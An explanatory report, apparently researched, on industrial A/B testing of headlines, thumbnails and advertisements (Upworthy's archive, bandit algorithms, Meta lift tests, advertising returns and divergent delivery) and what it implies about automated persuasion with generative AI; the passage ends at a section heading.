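# Industrial A/B Testing of Media Content and What It Shows About Automated Persuasion

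## How does A/B testing of media content work?

An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to see different versions, called variants, of the same content and compares the results. News sites test headlines, video platforms test the thumbnail images that represent videos, and advertisers and political campaigns test advertisements and fundraising emails. The tests cost little once the software exists, and large companies run them constantly. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues report in *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026) that Microsoft alone runs about 100,000 A/B tests a year.

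For most of the history of A/B testing, people wrote the variants and software counted the responses. Generative AI can now write the variants too, so this commercial practice could become a basis for automated persuasion. How strong that persuasion could be depends partly on how much people's reactions change when a sender swaps one version of a message for another, which A/B tests have measured for years.

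### One headline test, step by step

Upworthy, a US publisher founded in 2012 to spread "stuff that matters", tested its articles in a loop: write variants, assign people to them at random, measure the results, select a variant, and write the next round. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) reconstructed this system from the company's databases and staff interviews. One test concerned a story about gas drilling in New York.

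The writing came first. Upworthy commonly required editors to propose 25 headlines for a story, according to Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, and only the most promising went into a test. Here there were three. Whenever a browser requested a page, the website's software picked one of the three at random and built it into the page. It then counted views and clicks. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, give the counts:

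| Headline | Views | Clicks | Clicks per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" | 2,675 | 15 | 0.56% |
| "How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked…" | 2,639 | 19 | 0.72% |
| "Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing Between New York…" | 2,734 | 34 | 1.24% |

Human editors watched the counts on a dashboard, stopped a test when they thought they had seen enough, and chose the headline for the whole site. Sometimes they chose one that had not come first. If none of the results satisfied them, they reworked the material and ran another test.

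A test compares whole variants, so the click counts don't show why one did better. The extra clicks may have come from Yoko Ono's name, the hint of a lone heroine, or the phrase "Catastrophic Gas Fracking" at the end, but the editor can only infer which.

### Why random assignment permits a causal conclusion

Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation* (2020), the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments, that heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay. Any comparison of people who happened to see different things can mislead in the same way, because whatever led them to see different things may also explain why they behaved differently.

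Random assignment removes the link between readers' traits and the headline they see. If a coin toss decides who sees which headline, the groups will on average be alike in age, mood, politics and everything else, including traits nobody recorded. Any difference in clicks then comes from the headline, chance or both, and statistics can estimate how large a difference chance alone would be likely to produce.

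An A/B test can mislead when users are not assigned to versions at random. In an *Author Correction* (2024), Matias and colleagues reported that a caching fault had probably stopped Upworthy's site from assigning headlines at random between June 2013 and January 2014, which affected up to 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total. Staff believed that the site's audience could change from day to day, for instance when a story about a celebrity drew that celebrity's fans. A headline that the cache served for a long stretch may therefore have done better because of who was visiting at the time. Advertising platforms deliberately create a similar problem. Google Ads shows each advertisement to the users most likely to click on it, so two advertisements in a so-called A/B test reach different audiences. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues do not count such comparisons as experiments.

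Even a sound headline test is limited as evidence about persuasion. Upworthy's writers had no concept of a control group, so their tests ranked headlines against each other but could not show what would have happened if readers had seen no headline.

### What a test measures

Click-through rate is clicks divided by the number of times the site showed the content. Conversion is the action the sender ultimately wants, such as a purchase, donation or sign-up. Engagement is a loose term for measured reactions such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. A persuasive effect is the change in an attitude or vote intention that a message causes, measured in percentage points against a control group.

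Testers usually report results as lift, the relative improvement of one variant over another. *How Headline Testing works* (Radke, 2025), a manual page for the newsroom tool Parse.ly, gives the example of a click-through rate that rises from 4% to 5%. The absolute change is one percentage point and the lift is 25%. In the fracking test, the Yoko Ono headline had a lift of 122% over the water-supply headline, but the absolute gain was 0.68 percentage points, or about seven more readers for every thousand views.

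These measures also belong to different stages of influence: attention, attitude and behaviour. A click is evidence of attention. Attitude, such as whether the article changed a reader's opinion of fracking, usually has to be measured with a survey. Donating to a campaign after reading the article is behaviour. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next, since a headline can attract many clicks from people who leave the article annoyed and unconvinced.

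Clicks are easier to count than opinions, so most systems optimize a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. In 2012 an employee of Microsoft's search engine Bing tested longer headlines on advertisements. Revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the US alone. Kohavi, Tang and Xu add that revenue by itself would be a bad target, since a team could raise it by filling the page with advertisements. Bing therefore weighs revenue against signs of user satisfaction, such as how often people come back. Chartbeat's *Thompson Sampling Methodology* describes another newsroom tool, which combines clicks with a measure of reading to discourage clickbait.

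### How many people a test needs

Two conventions set the size of a test. Significance at 5% means that if two variants are in truth equally good, the test will wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. Power of 80% means that if a difference of the chosen size exists, the test will detect it four times in five. At those standards each variant needs roughly

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the current click-through rate and d is the smallest absolute difference worth detecting. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The 16 is a rounding of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match 5% significance and 80% power.

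If the click-through rate is 1.5% and the test is meant to detect a lift of 10%, the difference d is 0.15 percentage points. The sample size is then n = 16 × 0.015 × 0.985 / 0.0015², or about 105,000 people per variant. Because d is squared, halving the lift quadruples the number of people needed. A lift of 5% requires about 420,000 people per variant, and a lift of 1% requires about 10.5 million. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of company experiments, put typical lifts below 1%.

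Upworthy did no such calculation. Its variants averaged 3,569 views at a click-through rate of 1.52%, and by the same formula, the smallest lift a test of that size could reliably detect is about 54%. The fracking test provides just enough evidence to tell its headlines apart. If the Yoko Ono and water-supply headlines were equally good, a gap as wide as theirs would turn up less than one time in a hundred. The gap between the winner and the runner-up would turn up about one time in twenty if those two were equally good, which is the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

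Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find, because a small effect reaches statistical significance in them only when chance inflates the estimate. A study in the *Journal of Consumer Research* reported that rounded corners on web elements raised click-through by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three commercial websites with roughly two to three million users each and measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

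The chance that a winner "significant at 5%" is really better depends on how often new ideas work. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) found documentation for testing software, and books on the subject, that wrongly give this chance as 95%. On heavily optimized sites, perhaps one idea in ten works. At that rate, 100 out of 1,000 ideas work, and tests with 80% power catch 80 of them. The other 900 have no effect, but about 22 of them show a significant improvement by luck. Even with tests of the proper size, more than a fifth of the declared winners are no better than the original.

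### Fixed splits and bandit algorithms

The tests so far use a fixed split, in which every variant gets an equal share of traffic until the test ends. This gives a clean comparison, but a large part of the audience sees the weaker variants during the test, and news goes stale within a day or two. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes this practice at Yahoo, where the test ran for the first hour after an article was published, and that hour accounted for 24% of all views.

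A bandit algorithm moves traffic toward the variants that are performing better while the test is running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

Thompson sampling, the version that newsroom tools tend to use, gives each variant a share of traffic equal to its probability of being the best. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) works through an example with three options, which can be treated here as headlines with unrealistically high click rates. A has 600 clicks from 1,000 views, B has 400 from 1,000, and C has 2 from 5. For each headline, the algorithm keeps a curve (a beta distribution) showing how plausible each click rate is, and the curve narrows as views accumulate.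 When a visitor arrives, the algorithm draws one rate at random from each curve and shows the headline with the highest draw. It then records whether the visitor clicked and updates that headline's curve.

With these numbers, A gets about 82% of the traffic, B practically none and C 18%. B and C have the same 40% record, but after 1,000 views B is almost certainly worse than A, while five views are too few to judge C. C therefore keeps getting views until it is clear whether it is also worse than A. Applied to the final counts of the fracking test, the same rule would send about 97% of further views to the Yoko Ono headline, nearly 3% to the "Un-Fracked" headline and well under 1% to the one about the water supply.

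In a simulation based on Yahoo's own click rates, Mao and colleagues found that Thompson sampling brought a modest gain over a fixed split, with 3.69% more clicks over an article's life. Most of the gain came in the first hour, when Thompson sampling brought 13.54% more clicks. After that the advantage was 1%, because the fixed split had nearly always found the right headline by then.

However, bandits make it harder to compare variants. Shifting traffic in the middle of a test can bias the result if conditions also change, according to Unofficial Google Data Science's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020). Suppose two headlines are equally good, and readers click on either at a rate of 1% in the morning and 2% in the evening. An early lucky streak leads the algorithm to raise headline A's share of traffic from half in the morning to 90% in the evening. With 1,000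 views in each period, A ends the day at 1.64% and B at 1.17%. The raw totals show a 41% lift for A, even though the headlines are equally good. This may not matter much to an editor who wants clicks today, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to learn from the result what kind of headline works.

### From coupons to web platforms

Advertisers tested copy long before the web. In *Scientific Advertising* (1923), Claude Hopkins, an American advertising man, described how firms put an identifying key on each advertisement, counted the coupons that came back and worked out the cost per reply. The split run made the comparison fairer by placing two versions of an advertisement in different copies of the same issue of a newspaper or magazine. The advertising executive David Ogilvy liked to end both versions with the offer of a free sample and choose the headline that drew more requests.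 Coupon counts were also a proxy metric, and an imperfect one. *The History of Copytesting* relates that when the maker of Ipana toothpaste looked into who was sending in its coupons, it found that most came from habitual clippers, many of whom already used the product.

The web cut the wait for results from weeks to minutes. Google ran its first A/B test in 2000, on the number of search results to display. William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for clinical trials in 1933, and *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) recounts that technology companies rediscovered it in the 2000s. By January 2013, Google Analytics (2013) was offering bandit experiments to website owners. *The Washington Post* introduced its own tool, Bandito, in February 2016 to vary headlines, images and teaser text automatically, as Kaufman reported in *Washington Post Introduces In-House Tool to Optimize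 Content* (2016).

### Degrees of automation

Software began choosing headlines before it began writing them. Upworthy's editors made each choice themselves, while Yahoo's system promoted the leading headline after an hour. Parse.ly and Bandito shift traffic between headlines as clicks come in. In all these cases, people still wrote the headlines. Generative AI also does the writing, as in Meta's AI advertising systems. In a closed loop, measured audience reactions determine what the system generates next, with little or no human choice in between.

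| Degree | Who writes the variants | How selection works | Where the next round comes from | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual test | A person | A person reads the results and chooses | A person | Every variant and every choice |
| Automatic winner | A person | Software promotes the leader after a set period | A person | Every variant |
| Bandit | A person | Software shifts traffic continuously | A person | Every variant |
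| AI drafting | An AI model | Software or a person | A person requests new drafts | Every variant, before it runs |
| Closed loop with checks | An AI model | Software | An AI model, using measured reactions | Limits set in advance, samples checked |
| Closed loop without review | An AI model | Software | An AI model, using measured reactions | None |

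## What have headline, thumbnail and video tests shown about winning attention?

Companies rarely publish their A/B tests. Upworthy's are public because Good Worldwide, the company it merged with in 2017, shared the old databases with researchers. Matias and colleagues used them to build an archive of every test Upworthy ran between January 24, 2013 and April 30, 2015. It holds 32,487 experiments with 150,817 variants, each usually a headline paired with an image. Upworthy assigned visitors to variants about 538 million times, and visitors clicked 8.2 million times.

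Upworthy sometimes put the tested item at the bottom of a page, where some visitors never saw it, so the click rates measure the effect of placing a headline on a page rather than the effect of reading it. When the data were released, the first research teams could explore 4,873 tests but had to commit to their hypotheses before they received the main set of 22,743. This made it hard to find a pattern in the data and then present it as a prediction.

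Two outside researchers, Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson, uncovered the caching fault described above when they noticed that variants in the same test had received unequal numbers of views. Proper random assignment would rarely produce such gaps. In their correction, Matias and colleagues advise leaving out every test from the affected months when studying cause and effect. According to Matias, seven teams that had already published causal findings re-ran their analyses without the doubtful tests, and no finding materially changed. He adds that a few thousand more experiments would be unlikely to overturn a result drawn from more than 25,000. But an Upworthy editor who relied on a single test in the autumn of 2013 could have been misled by the fault.

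### Which words win clicks

Robertson and colleagues used the main set to test the newsroom belief that bad news sells. After they dropped the tests in which the headline did not vary, 12,448 tests remained, with 53,699 headlines and over 205 million views. They counted the positive and negative words in each headline with a standard dictionary, and compared headlines only with others for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These percentages are relative changes, so at the average click-through rate of 1.39%, a negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 views.

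The effect of negative words depended on the emotion they expressed. Sad words raised clicks, while fearful words lowered them, which the team had not predicted. Angry words made no clear difference.

In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) arranged the same data as 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair for one story with one image, and estimated which kinds of word were more common in the winners. Words such as "I" and "my" helped most. By their estimates, a headline with one of these beats an otherwise equal rival about 56% of the time. The figure is 55% for "he", "she" and similar pronouns, just under 55% for negative words, and 46% for "we" and "our". Positive words had no significant effect, and neither did "you", although earlier research had linked it to popular news headlines.

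*The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) used thousands of Upworthy experiments to test factors described as engaging in psychology, marketing research and industry guides. Before the tests, people checked that the text measures captured those factors. The factors did affect clicks, but sometimes in the opposite direction from the advice given to headline writers.

Whether simpler headlines win more clicks seems to depend on how simplicity is measured. Harvard Kennedy School's *Readers prefer simpler headlines unless they are journalists* summarizes work by Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), who analysed over 30,000 tests from Upworthy and *The Washington Post* and found that simpler headlines drew more clicks. Gligorić and colleagues had found no significant effect for a common readability score based on the length of words and sentences. One pair of *Post*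 headlines, quoted in ScienceBlog's *Simple headlines attract more online news readers*, shows why the effect of simplicity is hard to isolate. The winner was "Meghan and Harry are talking to Oprah. Here's why they shouldn't say too much." The loser was a question about whether the couple were "spilling royal tea to Oprah". The winner is simpler, but it also avoids slang, uses a statement instead of a question and offers an explanation.

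### How much of the result wording explains

Individual words predict very little about which headline will get more clicks. Using all eleven of their features together, Gligorić and colleagues could pick the better headline in 54.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The model's pseudo R-squared was about 0.01, meaning that it fit the results about 1% better than a coin toss would. Among the pairs with the widest gaps in click-through rate, accuracy reached only 58.3%. Fitting the model to more than four times as many pairs did not significantly help. Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021) had similarly judged, from tests that many publishers ran through Chartbeat, that any particular way of writing headlines makes only a marginal difference.

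This limit came mostly from relying on word counts rather than from the headline text itself. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained a small language model on Upworthy tests from before October 2014 and evaluated it on 2,892 headline pairs from later tests. It picked the winner 86.5% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the same model without that training. Anthropic's far larger Claude Opus 5.5, simply asked to judge, scored 72.1%, and a plain statistical model that used the headlines' individual words and two-word phrases scored 69.4%.

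The 86.5% figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because Jung and An chose the most clearly separated pair from each experiment and left out experiments that had no such pair. The trained model was right 46% of the time in the ordinary task of picking the best of all the headlines for a story, which had about four on average. In some of its misses, the observed winner will have won by chance. Still, the meaning of a whole headline evidently helps a good deal in predicting which version people will click, far more than a list of power words does.

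Training also corrected the untrained model's bias toward headlines with question marks, which tended to lose in the real tests. For example, readers clicked "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" more than four times as often as a version that asked why no one was calling Batman crazy, but both the untrained model and Opus 5.5 chose the question.

### The size of a typical gain

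smartocto's *Data tell DPG Media which headlines work* reports that across 9,000 tests at 57 media titles, winning headlines received nearly 20% more clicks on average than the original. smartocto sells the testing tool, and picking winners inflates such figures even when everyone is honest.

Suppose an editor tests five equally good headlines, each with a true click-through rate of 1.52%, and each gets Upworthy's average of 3,569 views. Chance will typically move each measured rate up or down by about 0.2 percentage points. The highest of the five will on average be about 0.24 points too high, an apparent lift of about 16% even though the editor has gained nothing. Larger tests reduce this error, and if the headlines really differ, some of the measured gain is real. But a fair estimate requires testing the winner again on new visitors, which an editor has little reason to do when the story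 is going stale.

So a typical headline gain is probably well below 20%, though no study of the Upworthy data gives a single figure. Differences as large as the one in the fracking test do occur, but they are hard to produce on purpose because no feature in the word studies has an effect nearly that large.

### Thumbnails, artwork and watch time

A video platform can measure whether people keep watching after they click. In 2024 YouTube widely released Test & Compare, a tool that lets creators test up to three thumbnails for a video by showing them to different viewers for up to two weeks. In 2025 the company extended it to titles and to combinations of title and thumbnail. The version with the largest share of watch time wins. According to YouTube's help pages, the company uses this measure instead of click-through rate because it wants the test to favour engagement with the video as a whole.

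The choice of metric can reverse the result. Suppose two thumbnails are each shown 10,000 times. The first, which shows an explosion that never happens in the video, gets 600 clicks, but those viewers stay for only two minutes on average. The second gets 400 clicks from viewers who stay for an average of four minutes. The first gets 50% more clicks, but the second produces more total watch time, at 1,600 minutes against 1,200.

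Watch time is also harder to influence with words. Jung and An trained their model on records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Given only text, it correctly predicted watch time 56% of the time, which is not far from chance. On a different collection of short videos, it correctly predicted which would get more likes per view 72% of the time from the title, and 79% with still frames added. A video's packaging can therefore have a large effect on its clicks and likes, but probably a much smaller one on how long people watch.

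Netflix tests the artwork that represents each film and series. In 2016 it described an early test of new images for *The Short Game*, a documentary about child golfers. The best image raised the share of members who played the film by 14%. Netflix also tracked how much of a title people watched, to avoid rewarding images that misled them. By 2017 it had moved from choosing one winning image for everyone to showing different images to different members. *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (2017), by Chandrashekar, Amat and colleagues, engineers at the company, describes doing this with a contextual bandit, a bandit algorithm that also uses data about the viewer. For *Good Will Hunting*, a member who watches romances might see an image of the couple, while a fan of comedies might see Robin Williams.

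### What testing changed in newsrooms

For a 2019 article in *Media and Communication*, Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed people who worked with headline tests in US newsrooms. They found that testing was changing the workflow and the way staff wrote headlines, and that a newsroom might try as many as a dozen headlines on a single article. Writing the headline used to be one of the last steps before publication, but with testing the work continues after the article is published.

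Tests also give editors information that their own taste does not. Shulman and colleagues repeated part of their study with journalists, who did not share the general readers' preference for simple headlines. A newsroom that picks headlines by vote may therefore choose ones that appeal to journalists more than to general readers.

The larger change came when many publishers imitated Upworthy's headlines. By the end of 2013, according to Matias and colleagues, people were sharing Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream US media combined. Other media organizations complained, and in March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologized: "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". In 2016 Facebook changed its feed ranking to show less content in Upworthy's style. No A/B test on Upworthy's own site could have predicted any of this, because each test compared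 one Upworthy headline with another, with other publishers' headlines assumed fixed.

### Do readers tire of a winning style?

Robertson and colleagues found that the age of the site mattered far more than the emotional tone of its headlines. The odds of a click were about 27% lower for headlines tested one standard deviation later in the archive, which would be nearly eight months if the tests were spread evenly. Wording that was one standard deviation more negative raised the odds by 1.5%. Robertson and colleagues suggest that clickbait worked best while it was new to people.

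That is a reasonable guess, but this part of the evidence compares readers in 2013 and 2015, not randomly assigned groups. Upworthy's page layout changed between those years, and the mix of people arriving from social media may have changed too. Boredom with Upworthy or more competition for the same readers would explain a decline across all headlines as well as distrust of a style would.

In *TEA-Time*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) examined whether one type of headline keeps its advantage over another in later months. They sorted headlines into 50 groups by meaning and followed two comparisons between groups through 2014, using other tests from the same months to predict how each advantage would change. Their more flexible method's predictions closely tracked the real monthly results for one comparison but moved in the opposite direction for the other. Typical click-through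 rates within a group shifted by about 15% from one month to the next, several times the effect of a negative word. A publisher who learns in February that a type of headline wins should probably test it again before relying on it in the summer.

There is some direct evidence on distrust, and it is mixed. The Engaging News Project's *Clickbait Headlines* reports that question headlines gave people a worse opinion of the headline and lower expectations of the story than traditional headlines did. Forward-reference headlines, which hint at something that only the article reveals, made no such difference, though most people associate this style with clickbait. Question headlines also drew fewer clicks in Upworthy's tests, so attitudes and clicks agree in their case.

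### From a click to a belief

The emotions that win clicks differ from those that keep people reading. Keller Center's *Emotional Language* describes studies in which anger, anxiety, excitement and hope in a text held readers' attention better than sadness or contentment did. In Upworthy's headlines, sadness increased clicks and fear reduced them. American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023), on the same line of research, warns that findings about one type of engagement may not apply to another. If findings about clicking don't apply even to reading, which happens seconds later, there is little reason to expect them to apply to agreement.

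The Upworthy archive cannot be used to test that last step, because it records no opinions, no reading time and nothing about individual people. Robertson and colleagues state that a preference for negative headlines does not show that readers felt more negative.

A better headline reliably brings more readers. At Upworthy's average click-through rate, 100,000 views bring 1,390 readers, and a generous lift of 20% would add 278. If the article changed the mind of one reader in twenty, a figure invented for illustration, the better headline would lead to about 14 more changed minds. The real figure can't be estimated from the tests because every variant led to the same article. The tests also provide no information about the more than 98,000 visitors who did not click, some of whom will have read the headline and perhaps believed it.

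## How much do tested advertisements change what people buy?

Headline tests measure only clicks, but advertisers can also measure sales because purchases are recorded. The largest platforms let advertisers compare people who could see an advertisement with a random group who could not. The lift in such an experiment is the improvement over showing no advertisement, whereas a headline test measures the improvement of one variant over another.

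### From impression to purchase

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls this comparison a lift test. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. Software randomly assigns each user to a test group or a control group. Whenever a user in either group is due to see an advertisement, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. If the tested advertisement wins, the software shows it to users in the test group but shows the runner-up to users in the control group. Both groups go through the same selection, so the advertisement is the only systematic difference between them. Code on the advertiser's website then reports purchases and registrations to Facebook, whether or not the person clicked (Gordon and Zettelmeyer, 2016).

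Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 large experiments at Facebook. The median lift was 28% for early steps toward a purchase (such as visiting a page), 19% for middle steps (such as adding an item to a cart), and 6% for final steps (such as buying it).

An advertisement can increase visits to a shop's website much more than it increases purchases. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people in the control group visit the website and 50 buy something, while in the test group 1,280 visit and 53 buy. Visits are 28% higher in the test group, but purchases are only 6% higher. About 1% of the additional 280 visitors buy, compared with 5% of the original visitors, because the advertisement mostly attracted people with a mild interest. An advertiser who judged the campaign by visits would overestimate its effect on purchases more than fourfold.

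If one person in 200 would have bought the product anyway, a lift of 6% adds only three buyers for every 10,000 people.

### Why sales effects are hard to measure

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments with large US retailers and financial firms. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and the median campaign reached more than a million people. Even at that size, most of the experiments could not show whether the advertising had made money.

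The difficulty is that individual spending varies enormously. In any two weeks most people buy nothing from a given retailer and a few spend a lot. Using median figures from the retail experiments, Lewis and Rao describe a typical campaign in which the average person spends $7 and the standard deviation is $75. The campaign costs $0.14 per person, and the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit. The return on investment is then

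ROI = (0.5 × extra sales per person − $0.14) / $0.14

To earn a healthy return of 25%, the advertising has to raise sales by $0.35 per person, a lift of 5%. Now suppose that the retailer runs an experiment on two million people, with one million in each group, and measures exactly $0.35. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$75 × √(2 / 1,000,000) = $0.106

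The 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors in each direction) runs from $0.14 to $0.56 of extra sales per person, so the retailer can be fairly sure that the advertising raised sales. But the return on the advertising could be anywhere from −49% to +99%, so the retailer can't tell whether it lost about half its money or nearly doubled it. Narrowing the interval for the return to five percentage points on either side would take about 440 million people, more than the population of the United States.

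The real experiments were similar. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on advertising is more than 100 percentage points wide. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could distinguish a 10% return. Lewis and Rao caution that small firms and new products may be different, since an advertisement can make a larger difference to sales that start near zero.

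Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who did not is cheaper than running an experiment, but it can overstate the advertisement's effect because advertisers aim at people who are already likely to buy. The president of comScore, which supplies data to advertisers, called this comparison "straightforward" in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2008 and reported a 300% improvement among those who had seen the advertising. Suppose that 1% of people would buy a product without any advertising, and that the people an advertiser selects are a tenth more likely to buy, at 1.1%. The selection alone then accounts for one additional buyer per 1,000 people. By Lewis and Rao's arithmetic, a cheap online advertisement may need to produce only one additional buyer per 6,000 people to pay for itself, so the bias would be six times as large as the effect needed to break even.

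Even Facebook's own data about its users could not replace a control group. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon and colleagues applied modern statistical methods to more than 5,000 facts about each user to try to recover the results of the experiments without using the random assignment. For final steps such as purchases, the true median lift was 6% and the median error was 62 percentage points. For early steps, the median error was 115 points.

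### Search and television

Non-experimental methods can overstate the returns on search advertising, because people see the advertisements when they are already looking for something to buy. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports experiments in which eBay switched off some of its search advertisements and compared sales with places where they kept running. The true returns were a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested. Advertisements on searches that included the name "eBay" had no measurable short-term benefit, since someone who types "eBay shoes" is already looking for eBay and can click the free link instead. On other searches, the advertisements brought in purchases from new and occasional customers. But most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers who would have bought anyway, so the average return was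 negative.

Television advertising is harder to randomize, so Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, used variation created by the way firms buy airtime. Firms buy as much as 80% of their airtime well in advance, often in bulk, and the leftover slots may be cheap in one city and unavailable in another. The amount of advertising in a given city and week therefore varies partly for reasons unrelated to local demand for the product. The researchers compared this variation with store sales for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods.

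They reported elasticities, the percentage change in present and future sales when advertising rises by 1%. The median was 0.014, so a brand that doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more. Two thirds of the estimates were not statistically different from zero. Earlier reviews of published studies had found average elasticities above 0.15, which would make the gain from doubling about 11%. Experiments in the 1980s that randomly varied the commercials sent to cable households gave an elasticity of 0.05 for established products, or a gain of about 3.5% from doubling.

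The evidence from Shapiro and colleagues is weaker than a randomized experiment because it assumes that firms did not time their local advertising to match temporary jumps in local demand. Such timing would make the advertising look more effective than it was, so it is unlikely to explain the small estimates. As a check, they also compared neighbouring counties on either side of television market borders.

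For more than 80% of the brands, the advertising in a typical week cost more than it earned. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that the full advertising schedule was profitable for only a third of the brands, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the true share could be higher. They suggest that some managers believe inflated estimates of advertising's effects, and that others fear hurting their careers by showing that their own advertising loses money.

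### When the worse advertisement wins

To choose between two advertisements, an advertiser usually runs a platform's ordinary A/B test, which has no control group. A platform such as Google Ads may show the two advertisements to different kinds of people. Researchers call this divergent delivery, and *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains how it arises.

To compare two advertisements, an advertiser first defines an audience, such as homeowners over 30 near Houston. The platform randomly divides this audience into two similar halves, one that can see only advertisement A and one that can see only B. But the budget covers only a small part of each half, so the platform has to choose whom to reach. Its algorithm predicts how likely each person is to respond to the advertisement, and this prediction counts in the auction along with the advertiser's bid. If a landscaper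 tests a message about saving water against one about beautiful gardens, the first may go mostly to people who post about nature and the second to people who like crafts and decorating. The platform reports the totals for each advertisement but doesn't break them down by the traits its algorithm used, so the advertiser can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the audience.

The worse advertisement can even win an A/B test. Braun and Schwartz imagine an audience of "Poets" and "Quants" and two advertisements, "Words" and "Numbers". The figures below can be read as extra sign-ups per 1,000 people reached.

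| Advertisement | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Quants among people reached | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The Words advertisement works better than the Numbers advertisement on both Poets and Quants. But Quants respond far more than Poets to either advertisement, and the algorithm sends Numbers mostly to Quants. Numbers therefore gets the higher overall result, about 24 (0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29), compared with about 20 for Words (0.58 × 12 + 0.42 × 31). If both advertisements had reached the same mix of people, with 57% Quants, Words would have won by about 23 to 20.

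This reversal requires two advertisements of similar strength, people who differ greatly in how readily they respond, and an algorithm that shows the weaker advertisement to the more responsive people. The first two conditions are common, since most variants differ little and some people are much more likely to buy than others. How often all three occur together is unknown, because advertisers do not see the data that would reveal a reversal.

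Adding a control group for each advertisement gives a sound estimate of each one's effect on the people who saw it, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the people who saw Words and the people who saw Numbers are still different people.

Braun and Schwartz came across divergent delivery while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff in 2018. They tested 14 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which reached 96,150 people aged 18 to 40. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the advertisements for a domestic violence officer, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw the advertisements with a male patrol officer in the foreground. This modest gap does not show that the wrong advertisement won. But gender is one of the few traits the platform reports, and the groups may have differed more in other traits that better predict a response.

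Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, have since measured the problem. They compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests from 2025 on 86 characteristics, most of them taken from the numerical profile that Meta uses to target advertisements. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 lift tests, the share was 0.16%, about what one would hope for from random assignment.

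Part of the imbalance in the A/B tests came from advertisers choosing different audiences or budgets for the two advertisements. Among tests where both advertisements had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding, 14.4% were still imbalanced when the goal was conversions. The figure was 5.1% when the goal was awareness, which depends less on the algorithm finding likely buyers.

Meta's researchers reply that divergent delivery is intended. An advertiser who plans to run the winning advertisement on Facebook will use the same algorithm afterwards, and so wants to know which combination of message and audience performs better. This defence is fair as long as the algorithm stays the same and the advertiser draws no broader conclusions from the test. But many advertisers do draw broader conclusions. For example, the analytics team of a Fortune 500 company told Braun and Schwartz that it tests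 ideas online and uses the results to choose television advertisements.

Academics have made the same mistake. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) addresses the marketing researchers who increasingly rely on these tools. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson had raised the problem in 2018, in a critique of field tests of advertisements matched to people's personalities. The problem applies equally to tests of AI-written advertisements if the platform chooses who sees each one.

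Careful settings can reduce the imbalance. Burtch and colleagues recommend asking the platform to reach as many people as possible, keeping everything but the advertisement identical, fixing where it appears, and showing it about once per person. They found only 20 past tests that met their strictest criteria, and these showed no clear sign of imbalance. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), an experiment on how comments under a social media post affect what people do, set its campaign to maximize reach instead of engagement to reduce the imbalance. An A/B test set up this way can show which message works better on the people it reached.

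### How often the declared winner is no better

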